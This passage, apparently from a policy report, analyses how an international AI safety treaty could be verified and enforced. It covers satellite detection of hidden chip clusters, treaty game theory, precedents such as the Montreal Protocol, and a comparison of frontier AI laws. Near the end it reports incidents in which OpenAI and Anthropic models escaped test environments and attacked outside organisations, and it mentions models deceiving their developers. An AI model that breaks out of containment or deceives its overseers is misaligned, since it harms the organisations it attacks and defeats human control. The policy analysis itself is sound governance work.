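Auditing a company's own records is another option. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, including who ran it and how long it took. Outsiders could then check what share of the company's computing power goes into making models more capable. They say the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to disguise their research as something else. They think the error could be about 6 per cent with additional measures.

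Undeclared chips are the hardest problem. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment large enough to see from space. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that found every data centre above that size in its sample of satellite images and missed all four below it. With 1,000 processors, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. With 100, the facility fits in a shipping container. Electricity records don't help much, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest of these sites.

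Ownership records narrow the search. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They also warn that a government that tried to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 processors might succeed. (The 10,000 figure rests on one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.)

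How well compliance can be checked therefore depends heavily on the compute threshold. At half its theoretical speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in less than three days, but would need about eight months to reach the FRONTIER Act's 10^26. MIRI's draft tries to close this gap by requiring governments to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s, but the clusters that satellites reliably detect are about 600 times larger. In about five months, even 16 H100s could exceed the draft's separate limit of 10^23 operations for retraining existing models. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit. That seems right for a treaty that covers only the largest training runs, but doubtful for one as strict as MIRI's.

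Employees may notice violations that satellites miss. MIRI's draft treaty would cancel any non-disclosure agreement that stops an employee from reporting a violation, and would require members to offer whistleblowers asylum. A large secret project needs many employees, so whistleblowing could be among the better safeguards, particularly in countries where staff can safely speak to a lawyer or a journalist.

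MIRI would also ban research that makes AI more capable, since better algorithms would otherwise undo the compute limit. Scher calls verifying this ban one of the plan's weak points. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor both. But the methods in MIRI's draft include interviewing researchers and tracking their jobs and whereabouts, which liberal democracies would have trouble reconciling with free speech and privacy. Monitoring people will also reveal less if AI systems take over much of the research.

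### What is easier between allies

Allied democracies would find much of this checking easier. Epoch AI located large data centres mainly from building permits, company documents and satellite images, and the first two are easier to obtain in countries with open records and a free press. Allies can also give one another electricity data and permission to fly over a site, which a hostile state would not offer. Easier monitoring could make an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between rival powers. In that model, cooperation holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains, and it becomes harder to sustain as computing power grows, because a secret project can then catch up faster.

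MIRI's draft could expose commercial secrets, because it would give an international agency all the training code for a large run, which may be among the most valuable things a developer owns. OpenAI might worry less about Chinese spies in the agency than about an inspector who later joins Mistral in Paris. The draft forbids the agency to share what it learns unless it finds a violation, but a company would still have to trust everyone with access. Peer review of national regulators would expose far less, but it relies on each government to be strict with its own companies, and O'Keefe admits that governments may be tempted to be lenient with their national champions.

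Military secrecy is a harder problem still. O'Keefe thinks Chips for Peace would work best if private companies do most frontier development, because governments may resist rules for their own projects. A defence exemption like the one in the Council of Europe's convention would create a large loophole in a treaty on training runs. Military and civilian models run on the same chips, sometimes in the same buildings, so a government could keep inspectors away from a forbidden run by calling it a defence project. As a compromise, governments could declare how many chips a military site holds and how much power it uses, without saying what the chips do. Allies would then know roughly how large a secret training run could be. MIRI's draft allows for lighter checks at sensitive sites but does not include the details.

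*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments deploy AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If this worked, states would need less intrusive monitoring of how others use AI, and would find it harder to exploit loopholes through their agents. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* similarly suggests that middle powers press for military AI designed to obey international law. But other governments would still need to confirm that the agents in use are the ones they examined and that nobody has retrained them. *Treaty-Following AI* also covers only agents that states deploy, so it would do little to stop a private company from training a dangerous model.

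### Whether it is worth drafting a treaty before negotiations

A common objection to detailed drafts is that they rarely shape the treaty governments sign. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union responded with its own plan, and neither became a treaty. The AI drafts are also far from settled. In August 2025 Scher described a limit of eight undeclared H100s, while MIRI's published draft sets it at 16, and the later version replaced a 15-member council with one led by two countries. MIRI calls its numbers guesses and says it is "not well-versed in international law".

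The usual reply is that a draft shows what governments would have to decide. To turn the September call's idea of convening states once a model crosses a threshold into a treaty clause, negotiators would have to say who reports a training run, who counts the operations, whether silence means consent and who can order a halt. They could reject every answer in MIRI's Article IV and still find its questions useful. A draft would help most if an accident suddenly made governments willing to act, since they would have little time to work out the questions themselves.

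Draft treaties may also be more useful if governments adopt them in parts. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with transparency and confidence-building and add the stricter parts later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who had recently published a full international plan, suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that it may be better to start with domestic rules. They think most of their domestic proposals could also work internationally, with some changes.

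## What treaty theory and earlier treaties predict

A well-drafted treaty can still fail because states do better by staying outside it. Economists have studied this problem mainly in environmental treaties, and many start from the idea of a self-enforcing agreement. No authority can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or remain in one, so a treaty lasts only if no member would gain by leaving. In a recent restatement, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

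### Ten states and one precaution

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) models identical states that each choose whether to take a costly action. Suppose there are ten states, and each can take a precaution that costs it 10 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 4. For AI, the precaution might be requiring developers to test their models before release.

A state acting alone would give up 10 to get 4, so it does nothing. If all ten take the precaution, each gives up 10 and receives 40, a gain of 30. But each state would rather let the other nine do it, because it would then receive 36 and give up nothing.

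If some of the states form a treaty, they can decide together what to do. Two members would each pay 10 for a benefit of 8, so they would not act. Three would each pay 10 for a benefit of 12, so they would. The stable number of members is the cost of acting divided by the benefit each state gets from one member's action, rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 10/4, which rounds up to 3.

| Members taking the precaution | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
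|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 9 | 26 | 36 |
| 10 | 30 | none outside |

If one of the three members left, the other two would stop taking the precaution, and the leaver would gain 0 instead of 2. If an outsider joined, its gain would fall from 12 to 6. So the treaty stays at three members, and the ten states gain 90 in total instead of a possible 300.

The ten might try to prevent this by agreeing that everyone stops if anyone leaves. Barrett objects that nobody would believe the threat. The nine remaining members would each have to give up 26 to punish the one that left, and they would do better to meet again and carry on without it. In a treaty of three, the same threat is credible because the two remaining members would be better off stopping.

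A member of the full treaty gains 6 by leaving, so a penalty on outsiders of at least 6 is enough to keep all ten in, provided the remaining members would actually impose it.

Barrett's most discouraging finding is that treaties attract the most members when they achieve the least. If the benefit of each precaution to each state falls from 4 to 1.1, all ten states will stay in without any penalty for leaving, but each gains only 1. If the benefit rises to 6, full membership would be worth 50 to each state, but only two would stay in. The problem disappears only if a precaution benefits the state taking it by more than it costs, because every state would then act without a treaty.

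### Where AI departs from the model

Barrett's model assumes identical states, but in reality one state holds most of the world's AI capability. Suppose that this leader's precaution is worth 30 to every state but costs the leader 75. If it acted alone, it would lose 45, while the other nine states would gain 270 in total. If each of the nine paid the leader 6, the leader would gain 9 and each of the others would gain 24. Inequality therefore need not prevent agreement. Finus and McGinty (2015), who model agreements with and without such payments, conclude that differences between states can even help.

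Each of the nine would still be tempted to leave the payments to the others. They would also need something to offer Washington, which already gets much of what they could offer through Pax Silica. Payments also invite renegotiation. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) gives the example of three regions that share a gain of 300 equally and need a majority to agree. Any two of them can propose a new deal that gives them 110 each and the third 80, and that deal can then be overturned in the same way.

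A leading state may also believe that it can win outright. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares an equal agreement with a race between two states, and finds that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still prefer the agreement. The choice depends on how much the leader values victory and how likely it thinks catastrophe is. In an invented example, the agreement is worth 1 to the leader, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. With an 80 per cent chance of winning and no risk of catastrophe, the race is worth 1.2, so the leader refuses the agreement. If the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent, the race is worth 0.84 and the leader should sign. The two options are equal at a risk of about 17 per cent.

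Governments disagree about that risk and about what caution would cost, whereas in Barrett's model everyone knows that the precaution costs 10 and is worth 4. An American official who thinks the benefit is close to zero would refuse to sign because the treaty is a bad bargain by that estimate, not to free-ride on other countries. A penalty strong enough to change the decision would look like coercion, and the United States might well retaliate.

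How much a state loses by being cautious also depends on what its rivals do, since part of the loss is falling behind them. A state that mainly fears falling behind will lose less from caution once its rivals are cautious too. If the loss in the example fell below 4 when all ten took part, nobody would want to leave and no penalty would be needed. A state that mainly wants to get ahead will lose more from caution once its rivals are cautious, because its best opportunity comes when everyone else has slowed down.

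Finally, Barrett assumes that states can see what the others are doing. If so, a treaty that can stop members from leaving can also stop them from cheating, because a cheat does no more harm than a state that leaves. With AI, a cheat could do more harm, because training a model at a secret site would give it a head start, whereas open withdrawal warns the other states, who can restart their own programmes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that countries might sign safety agreements but keep developing AI through classified programmes or private companies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that enforcement is the main obstacle to binding AI treaties and that AI needs more coordination than successful arms control did. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but Barrett's model suggests the same conclusion.

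### Clubs that penalise outsiders

Nordhaus proposes to counter free-riding with a club, a group of states that gives certain benefits only to its members. Members of his climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a tonne, and charge a tariff of perhaps 2 per cent on everything they import from countries that stay out.

Without penalties, the stable coalitions in his simplest model have only two or three countries. If the world consisted of ten equal countries, they would pair off and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level. His calculations suggest that participation would be high with a fairly low tariff, as long as the target price is no more than $50 a tonne.

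The tariff works because it is a trade penalty, separate from the members' climate commitments. If members punished a defector by polluting more, they would hurt themselves as well. In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff costs the outsider money and benefits the countries that charge it, so those countries have a reason to carry out the threat. With a 2 per cent tariff, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside. Its extra emissions would do about $16 billion of damage to other countries.

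The EU has since built something similar on its own. Its carbon border levy charges importers of certain goods for the emissions made in producing them, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. According to Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026), countries that sell more of those goods to the EU have been significantly more likely to adopt carbon pricing since 2019, when the EU announced the plan. Poorer countries have barely responded. The Potsdam Institute's *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* models which trading partners would gain by responding and names Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Three of the four have leverage over the AI chip supply, and all four are democracies that would be valuable members of a safety treaty.

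A club must be able to exclude outsiders without much harm to its members, and whether an AI club could do so depends on whether the United States joins. If it does, members could do this by denying chips to most other countries, although those countries would then have more reason to build their own, as China is doing. If it does not, excluding outsiders would mean giving up American AI services. Nordhaus's plan also includes changes to trade law that would forbid retaliation, and Washington would have no reason to accept them. If outsiders can retaliate, a small club may lose more than it gains, and the threat of exclusion becomes useful only after the club has grown.

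*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) models a climate club led by a few countries. Countries in the second tier must charge a fixed fraction of the leaders' carbon price or face tariffs. In the model, this cuts emissions four and a half times as much as countries would without coordination, and it needs no global agreement. But the stable first tier consists of the EU and the United States.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

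Steven Hoffman and colleagues studied the effects of treaties in general in a 2022 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to pool, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with his co-author Mathieu Poirier.

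The studies measured different outcomes, from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted each result to a common statistical scale and then compared six fields. Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their members intended. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour in the studies.

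In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman find that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This counts against the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on national oversight and reports to a conference. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also tended to do better, which favours a treaty among a few democracies over one drafted at the UN.

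The team's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed many of these comparisons in advance, including those by policy field, enforcement and number of countries involved. The researchers therefore did not simply search the data for striking results.

There is still good reason for caution, because states choose which treaties to join. Those that join may be states that would have behaved well anyway, or governments that want credit for signing and expect no consequences. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts this selection problem but argues that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them afterwards. Selection could also explain the result on enforcement, since states may accept sanctions mainly where they already expect to comply.

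Another weakness is that the common scale, the Z-statistic, measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance and so depends partly on how much data a study has. An average over a whole field can also hide a treaty that worked, such as the ozone agreement. Finding no measurable effect is weaker than showing there was none, particularly for security treaties, where success may mean that something terrible did not happen.

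Studies unexpectedly found that treaties had their largest effects around signing, much smaller ones at ratification and none when they came into force. Hoffman and Poirier think the negotiations themselves may change behaviour, by bringing officials together and attracting attention. Alternatively, governments may change their laws before they join, leaving little effect to measure later. If either explanation is right, the long wait for the Council of Europe's convention to come into force is less damaging than it looks, but less is also likely to change when it does.

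### Five agreements compared

The table sets out five agreements that differ in how they treat outsiders and in whether the United States took part.

| Agreement | Talks began, text agreed, in effect | Members | United States | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986, September 1987, January 1989 | 198, including the EU | Ratified in 1988 | About 99 per cent of controlled chemicals phased out |
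| Kyoto Protocol on climate | April 1995, December 1997, February 2005 | 192, including the EU | Signed, never ratified | Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half from 1990 to 2012 |
| Ottawa Convention on landmines | October 1996, September 1997, March 1999 | More than 160 at its peak | Never signed | Over 55 million stockpiled mines destroyed; recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to 3,500 in 2013, then rose |
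| Budapest Convention on cybercrime | 1997, November 2001, July 2004 | About 80 | Ratified in 2006 | One type of attack fell by about 12 per cent where states enforced it |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1983, April 1987, April 1987 | 35 | Founding member | Helped end one missile programme; no reliable overall estimate |

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to Barrett's full treaty with a penalty. It bans trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and in products that contain them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that members had never had to carry out this threat. The threat was credible because carrying it out would also have protected members, by stopping production from moving to non-members. Rich countries covered poorer countries' costs through a fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

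The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem. Ozone loss was so harmful, and substitutes so cheap, that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no one else did. The companies that made the chemicals were also the best placed to sell the substitutes. A treaty whose richest members were tempted to leave would therefore depend more on its penalty than Montreal did.

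The Kyoto Protocol set limits on emissions but no penalty for staying out. After President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, Canada and Japan would not ratify it without more generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. Canada's emissions were still 30 per cent above its target in 2005, and it later withdrew. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could hold out for a looser limit in that period or refuse to take part. Several members met their limits easily because their economies had collapsed after communism ended. It is hard to find a clear effect of the protocol on emissions after allowing for the kinds of country that joined.

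Barrett concludes that a climate treaty must get states to join, get them to comply and require them to change a great deal, and that progress on one usually makes the others harder to achieve. The Council of Europe's AI negotiators faced the same trade-off when they weakened the duties on companies so that more states would sign.

The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, is the best precedent for middle powers that want to act without the United States. Campaigners pressed for the talks, Canada led them, and governments agreed on a text within a year. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. The ban still helped, because a country that clears its own minefields protects its own people whatever the United States does. It may also have influenced countries that didn't join by making landmines less acceptable, and the United States largely stopped laying them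 without ever joining.

That influence has weakened as the threat of war has grown. In November 2024 the United States approved sending mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the convention. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the convention in 2025 and early 2026. Finland was one of the two countries that began the September call for control of frontier AI, so even a government that favours international rules may abandon a treaty when it feels threatened. The larger difficulty for AI is that the benefits of a ban are less local. A Canadian ban on dangerous training does little to protect Canadians from a model trained in Texas. A rights treaty is closer to the landmine case because it mostly protects people from their own governments and companies.

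The Budapest Convention began as a treaty among mostly democratic states and spread to every inhabited continent. The Council of Europe drafted it and set the same threshold for entry into force as the AI convention has. Members want the quicker help it offers in getting electronic evidence from abroad. In 2017, Hui, Kim and Wang estimated that attacks that flood a website with traffic fell by at least 11.8 per cent in countries that enforced the convention. They found no such fall in countries that had opted out of the duties to cooperate. They also found that some attacks moved elsewhere.

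Russia and China never joined. Russia promoted a rival UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. About 70 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including the United Kingdom but not the United States. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect and is too new to have had a measurable impact. Democracies can evidently start a treaty that spreads widely and still face a competing treaty two decades later.

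The G7 countries created the Missile Technology Control Regime without a treaty. Members follow shared guidelines on exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and each applies them through its own export laws. The regime helped to end Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi backing, but it did not stop North Korea or Iran. A 1990 US law strengthened the regime somewhat by allowing sanctions on foreign companies that trade in missile technology. But members can loosen the guidelines as easily as they adopted them. In 2020 the United States reinterpreted them on its own to export more large drones. A similar agreement on AI chips could also start quickly, but it would be as easy to weaken.

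### Which lessons apply to AI

The Montreal Protocol's threat to cut off trade carries over best to an AI treaty, because so few countries make advanced chips and nearly every other country needs them. But the threat worked with the largest producers of the restricted chemicals as members of the treaty. The protocol could not take effect until states accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals had ratified it. An AI treaty with the same rule for computing power could not take effect without the United States, because all other countries together have far less than two thirds of the world's computing power.

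Outside pressure can sometimes make the United States comply with a rule it dislikes. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against American steel tariffs in 2003, the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the coming election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect. But the United States already belonged to the WTO and valued its membership, whereas it would first have to be persuaded to join an AI treaty. An administration that uses tariffs freely might also respond to threats with threats of its own.

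The commercial advantage that helped the Montreal Protocol would carry over only in part to an AI treaty. Developers that already test their models thoroughly would gain from a rule that made competitors do the same, much as chemical companies gained from selling substitutes for banned chemicals. A treaty may need some powerful companies to profit from it, though Sacks calls this regulatory capture. But companies would have no obvious substitute to sell for a more capable model that the treaty forbids.

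Barrett advised dividing the climate problem among separate but linked agreements, each using the best enforcement available. He argued that a single treaty is only as strong as its most weakly enforced part. The same reasoning favours separate AI agreements on rights, frontier safety and chips. Members could enforce a chip agreement by withholding supplies, but they could hardly do the same under a rights agreement every time a welfare office failed to explain a decision.

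The precedents fit AI worst on speed. The Ottawa Convention took 29 months from the start of talks to entry into force, and the Budapest Convention took about seven years. The Council of Europe's committee received its AI mandate five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its convention has still not entered into force. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, a compute limit set when talks began would, 29 months later, allow models that would originally have needed about 14 times as much computation. Over seven years, the factor would be about 2,000.

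Elections add another kind of delay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that cooperation on AI safety needs commitment over years or decades, while political systems work on much shorter timescales. The American government that negotiated the Council of Europe's text left office within five months of signing it.

The Montreal Protocol offers a partial remedy. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying it again, and by 1998 they had adjusted or amended it seven times. An AI treaty could set its principles in the text and let members update the thresholds every few months. Governments could also apply the treaty provisionally, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. That agreement never formally entered into force, yet Poirier and Hoffman associate it with two of the largest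 intended effects in their analysis.

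## How rules already differ between democracies, and the rival bodies that have formed

Without a treaty, governments have written their own rules, and the result is fragmented governance, in which states apply different and uncoordinated rules to the same AI systems. The developer of a model trained in Texas may already have duties under California and EU law, and will have more under New York law from January 2027, while the US federal government only asks it to cooperate. These differences are the best evidence of what happens without a common regime, but the evidence is recent, as the EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

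### Frontier rules in five democracies

The table compares the main rules for developers of frontier models. The British, Japanese and South Korean entries describe the law as of early 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Main duties | Largest fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations or if the Commission designates the model | Test models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The European Commission's AI Office |
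| United States (federal) | Developers that volunteer | Give the government up to 30 days' access before release | None | None |
| California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York (from January 2027) | Same as California | Similar to California, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator |
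| United Kingdom | No law specific to frontier models | Existing laws on data, competition and online safety; voluntary testing | As those laws provide | Existing regulators |
| Japan | Businesses that develop or use AI | Cooperate with government policy | None | None; the government can investigate and advise |
| South Korea | Models above 10^26 operations that meet further tests, plus some uses of AI | Assess and reduce risks, tell users when they are dealing with AI | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT |

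The fines differ much more than the duties. A developer with $10 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. South Korea can fine a company that ignores an order to correct a problem, but the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year after the law took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Office can also demand documents, examine models and, in serious cases, request that a company withdraw one from the market, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients.

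The British government promised in July 2024 to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but by early 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies.

The American federal entry comes from the White House's order of June 2026, which expressly rules out any compulsory licence or permit (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The government also has separate agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. Meanwhile, it has tried to restrain the states. An order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

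US states have continued to pass their own AI laws. In 2026, Illinois passed a frontier AI law that requires outside evaluation, a requirement California and New York had both considered and dropped. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that such states increasingly set the national standard.

### What the EU postponed and what it kept

The EU changed its timetable for AI rules in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The largest change is for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess borrowers. Their developers and users now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For AI built into regulated products such as toys and medical devices, the deadline moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The main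 reason was that technical standards were not ready, so companies could not tell what would count as compliance.

The Omnibus did not change the rules for general-purpose models. They have applied since August 2025 to models released from that date, and the AI Office gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as planned. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus tightened some other rules. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without consent, and it widens the AI Office's sole authority over products that a company builds on its own group's models. The law's recitals say the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

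The EU therefore delayed the AI Act's rules protecting rights in everyday uses of AI, but kept to its schedule for the rules on catastrophic risk. The delay creates a problem for the Council of Europe's convention, which the EU promised to implement through the same Act. If the convention entered into force in April 2027, the earliest possible date, the EU would be a party to it for eight months before most of the Act's high-risk rules applied.

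### Where separate laws agree

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess each model's dangerous capabilities and mitigate the risks they find. Most also require developers to report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

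EU and American laws differ on which models and harms they cover. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's strictest duties but none of California's. The American laws count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 or 100 people, depending on the law, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The EU adds harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

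Even where two laws contain the same duty, a difference in definitions can change the result. Suppose a model breaks out of its developer's test environment and hacks another company, but nobody is hurt. New York will require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, sets out the events that count. Most involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Without that kind of deception, the developer would probably not have to report the incident. California's list is nearly identical. But the EU's code asks its signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, so a signatory would probably have to tell the AI Office, if the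 AI Act covers testing at all.

The companies contributed a good deal to this convergence. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed and that those that passed mostly match what developers already did. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has revived that requirement. New York then adopted California's thresholds and much of its wording. The June draft of a federal law "closely track[s]" the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

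Developers already have to keep most of the paperwork, so negotiators could write the procedural parts of a treaty quite quickly. These laws are less helpful for setting limits, because California and New York let each large developer decide what level of danger is too high and then hold the developer to its own framework. A treaty that required every developer to stop at the same level of danger would have to go beyond all of these laws.

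### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The AI Act describes the duties for general-purpose models only briefly, so the Commission asked independent experts to draft a code of practice that spells them out. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. TechInformed reports that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest for "overreach". No Chinese developer has signed.

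Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). But a year later Meta signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, days before the matching legal duty took effect (PPC Land, *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*). Meta seems to have judged each code by the burden it would impose, rather than rejecting European rules on principle.

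Google signed the EU code but not the Paris Call. Unlike the Paris Call, the code has a law with large fines behind it. A company that has to comply with that law anyway can sign the code to reduce its paperwork and be more certain about what the regulator expects. The Paris Call offers neither benefit, which suggests that voluntary texts attract reluctant companies mainly when they make it easier to obey a binding one.

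### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Act faces its first serious test over two incidents from summer 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, did not name the companies but said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On security, the office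 wants to know whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission says its panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents.

On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

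The companies have a plausible defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Several lawyers told Euronews that the incidents therefore fall outside the Commission's powers. Bloomberg's sources think they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of those models as well as their sale and use. But the article concerns risks at Union level, which may be why the Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. OpenAI's breach also took place before the AI Office had the power to impose fines.

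If the Commission wins the argument, the EU will have some legal influence over how American developers contain models inside their laboratories, without a treaty or Washington's consent. The Commission would still depend on what the companies choose to hand over, because it can fine them for withholding documents but cannot send inspectors to San Francisco unless the United States agrees. A win would also give the Trump administration another complaint in the trade dispute over European digital rules. If the Commission loses, the AI Act will have much the same gap for research as the Council of Europe's convention.

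### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have delayed or withheld several AI products in Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, after the Irish data protection authority raised questions. Meta paused its AI assistant in June 2024 at the same authority's request and launched a limited version in March 2025. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in Europe about five months later than in the United States and blamed the delay on the EU's competition rules for large platforms. OpenAI's video generator Sora arrived in the EU in February 2025, less than three months after its American launch.

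These delays are real, but few are evidence about frontier safety rules. They mostly involved privacy or competition law, and they happened before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. They were also temporary. Companies that dislike a rule have a motive to blame it for a delay, and they often launch products in stages for ordinary reasons, such as translation or a shortage of servers.

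Meta has gone furthest. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. The licences for several of these models let others download and modify them but give no rights to companies based in the EU. European businesses can still offer customers products that someone outside the EU has built on the models, so the licences restrict European developers more than European users.

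On 12 June 2026 the United States also used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who was not a US citizen, including Europeans, CSIS reports. The administration was worried about security because Mythos had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. No EU safety rule had interrupted allied countries' access to the most capable models in this way. A common regime would need rules on when a member may withhold a dangerous model from its allies, as well as on how developers test it.

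### The Brussels effect and regulatory arbitrage so far

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term, distinguishes two routes. A company may apply the European standard everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more, or a foreign parliament may find it easier to copy the law.

Company practice provides some evidence of the first route. The leading developers each train one main model and sell it worldwide, so a test they run to satisfy the AI Office protects Americans too. They also tend to have one core safety framework for all markets. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published theirs before the EU's duties took effect, so the EU may be confirming a practice more than exporting one. Companies also add documents for particular jurisdictions, such as Anthropic's separate compliance framework for California.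 Meta's licences show that a developer can also split the market when it wants to.

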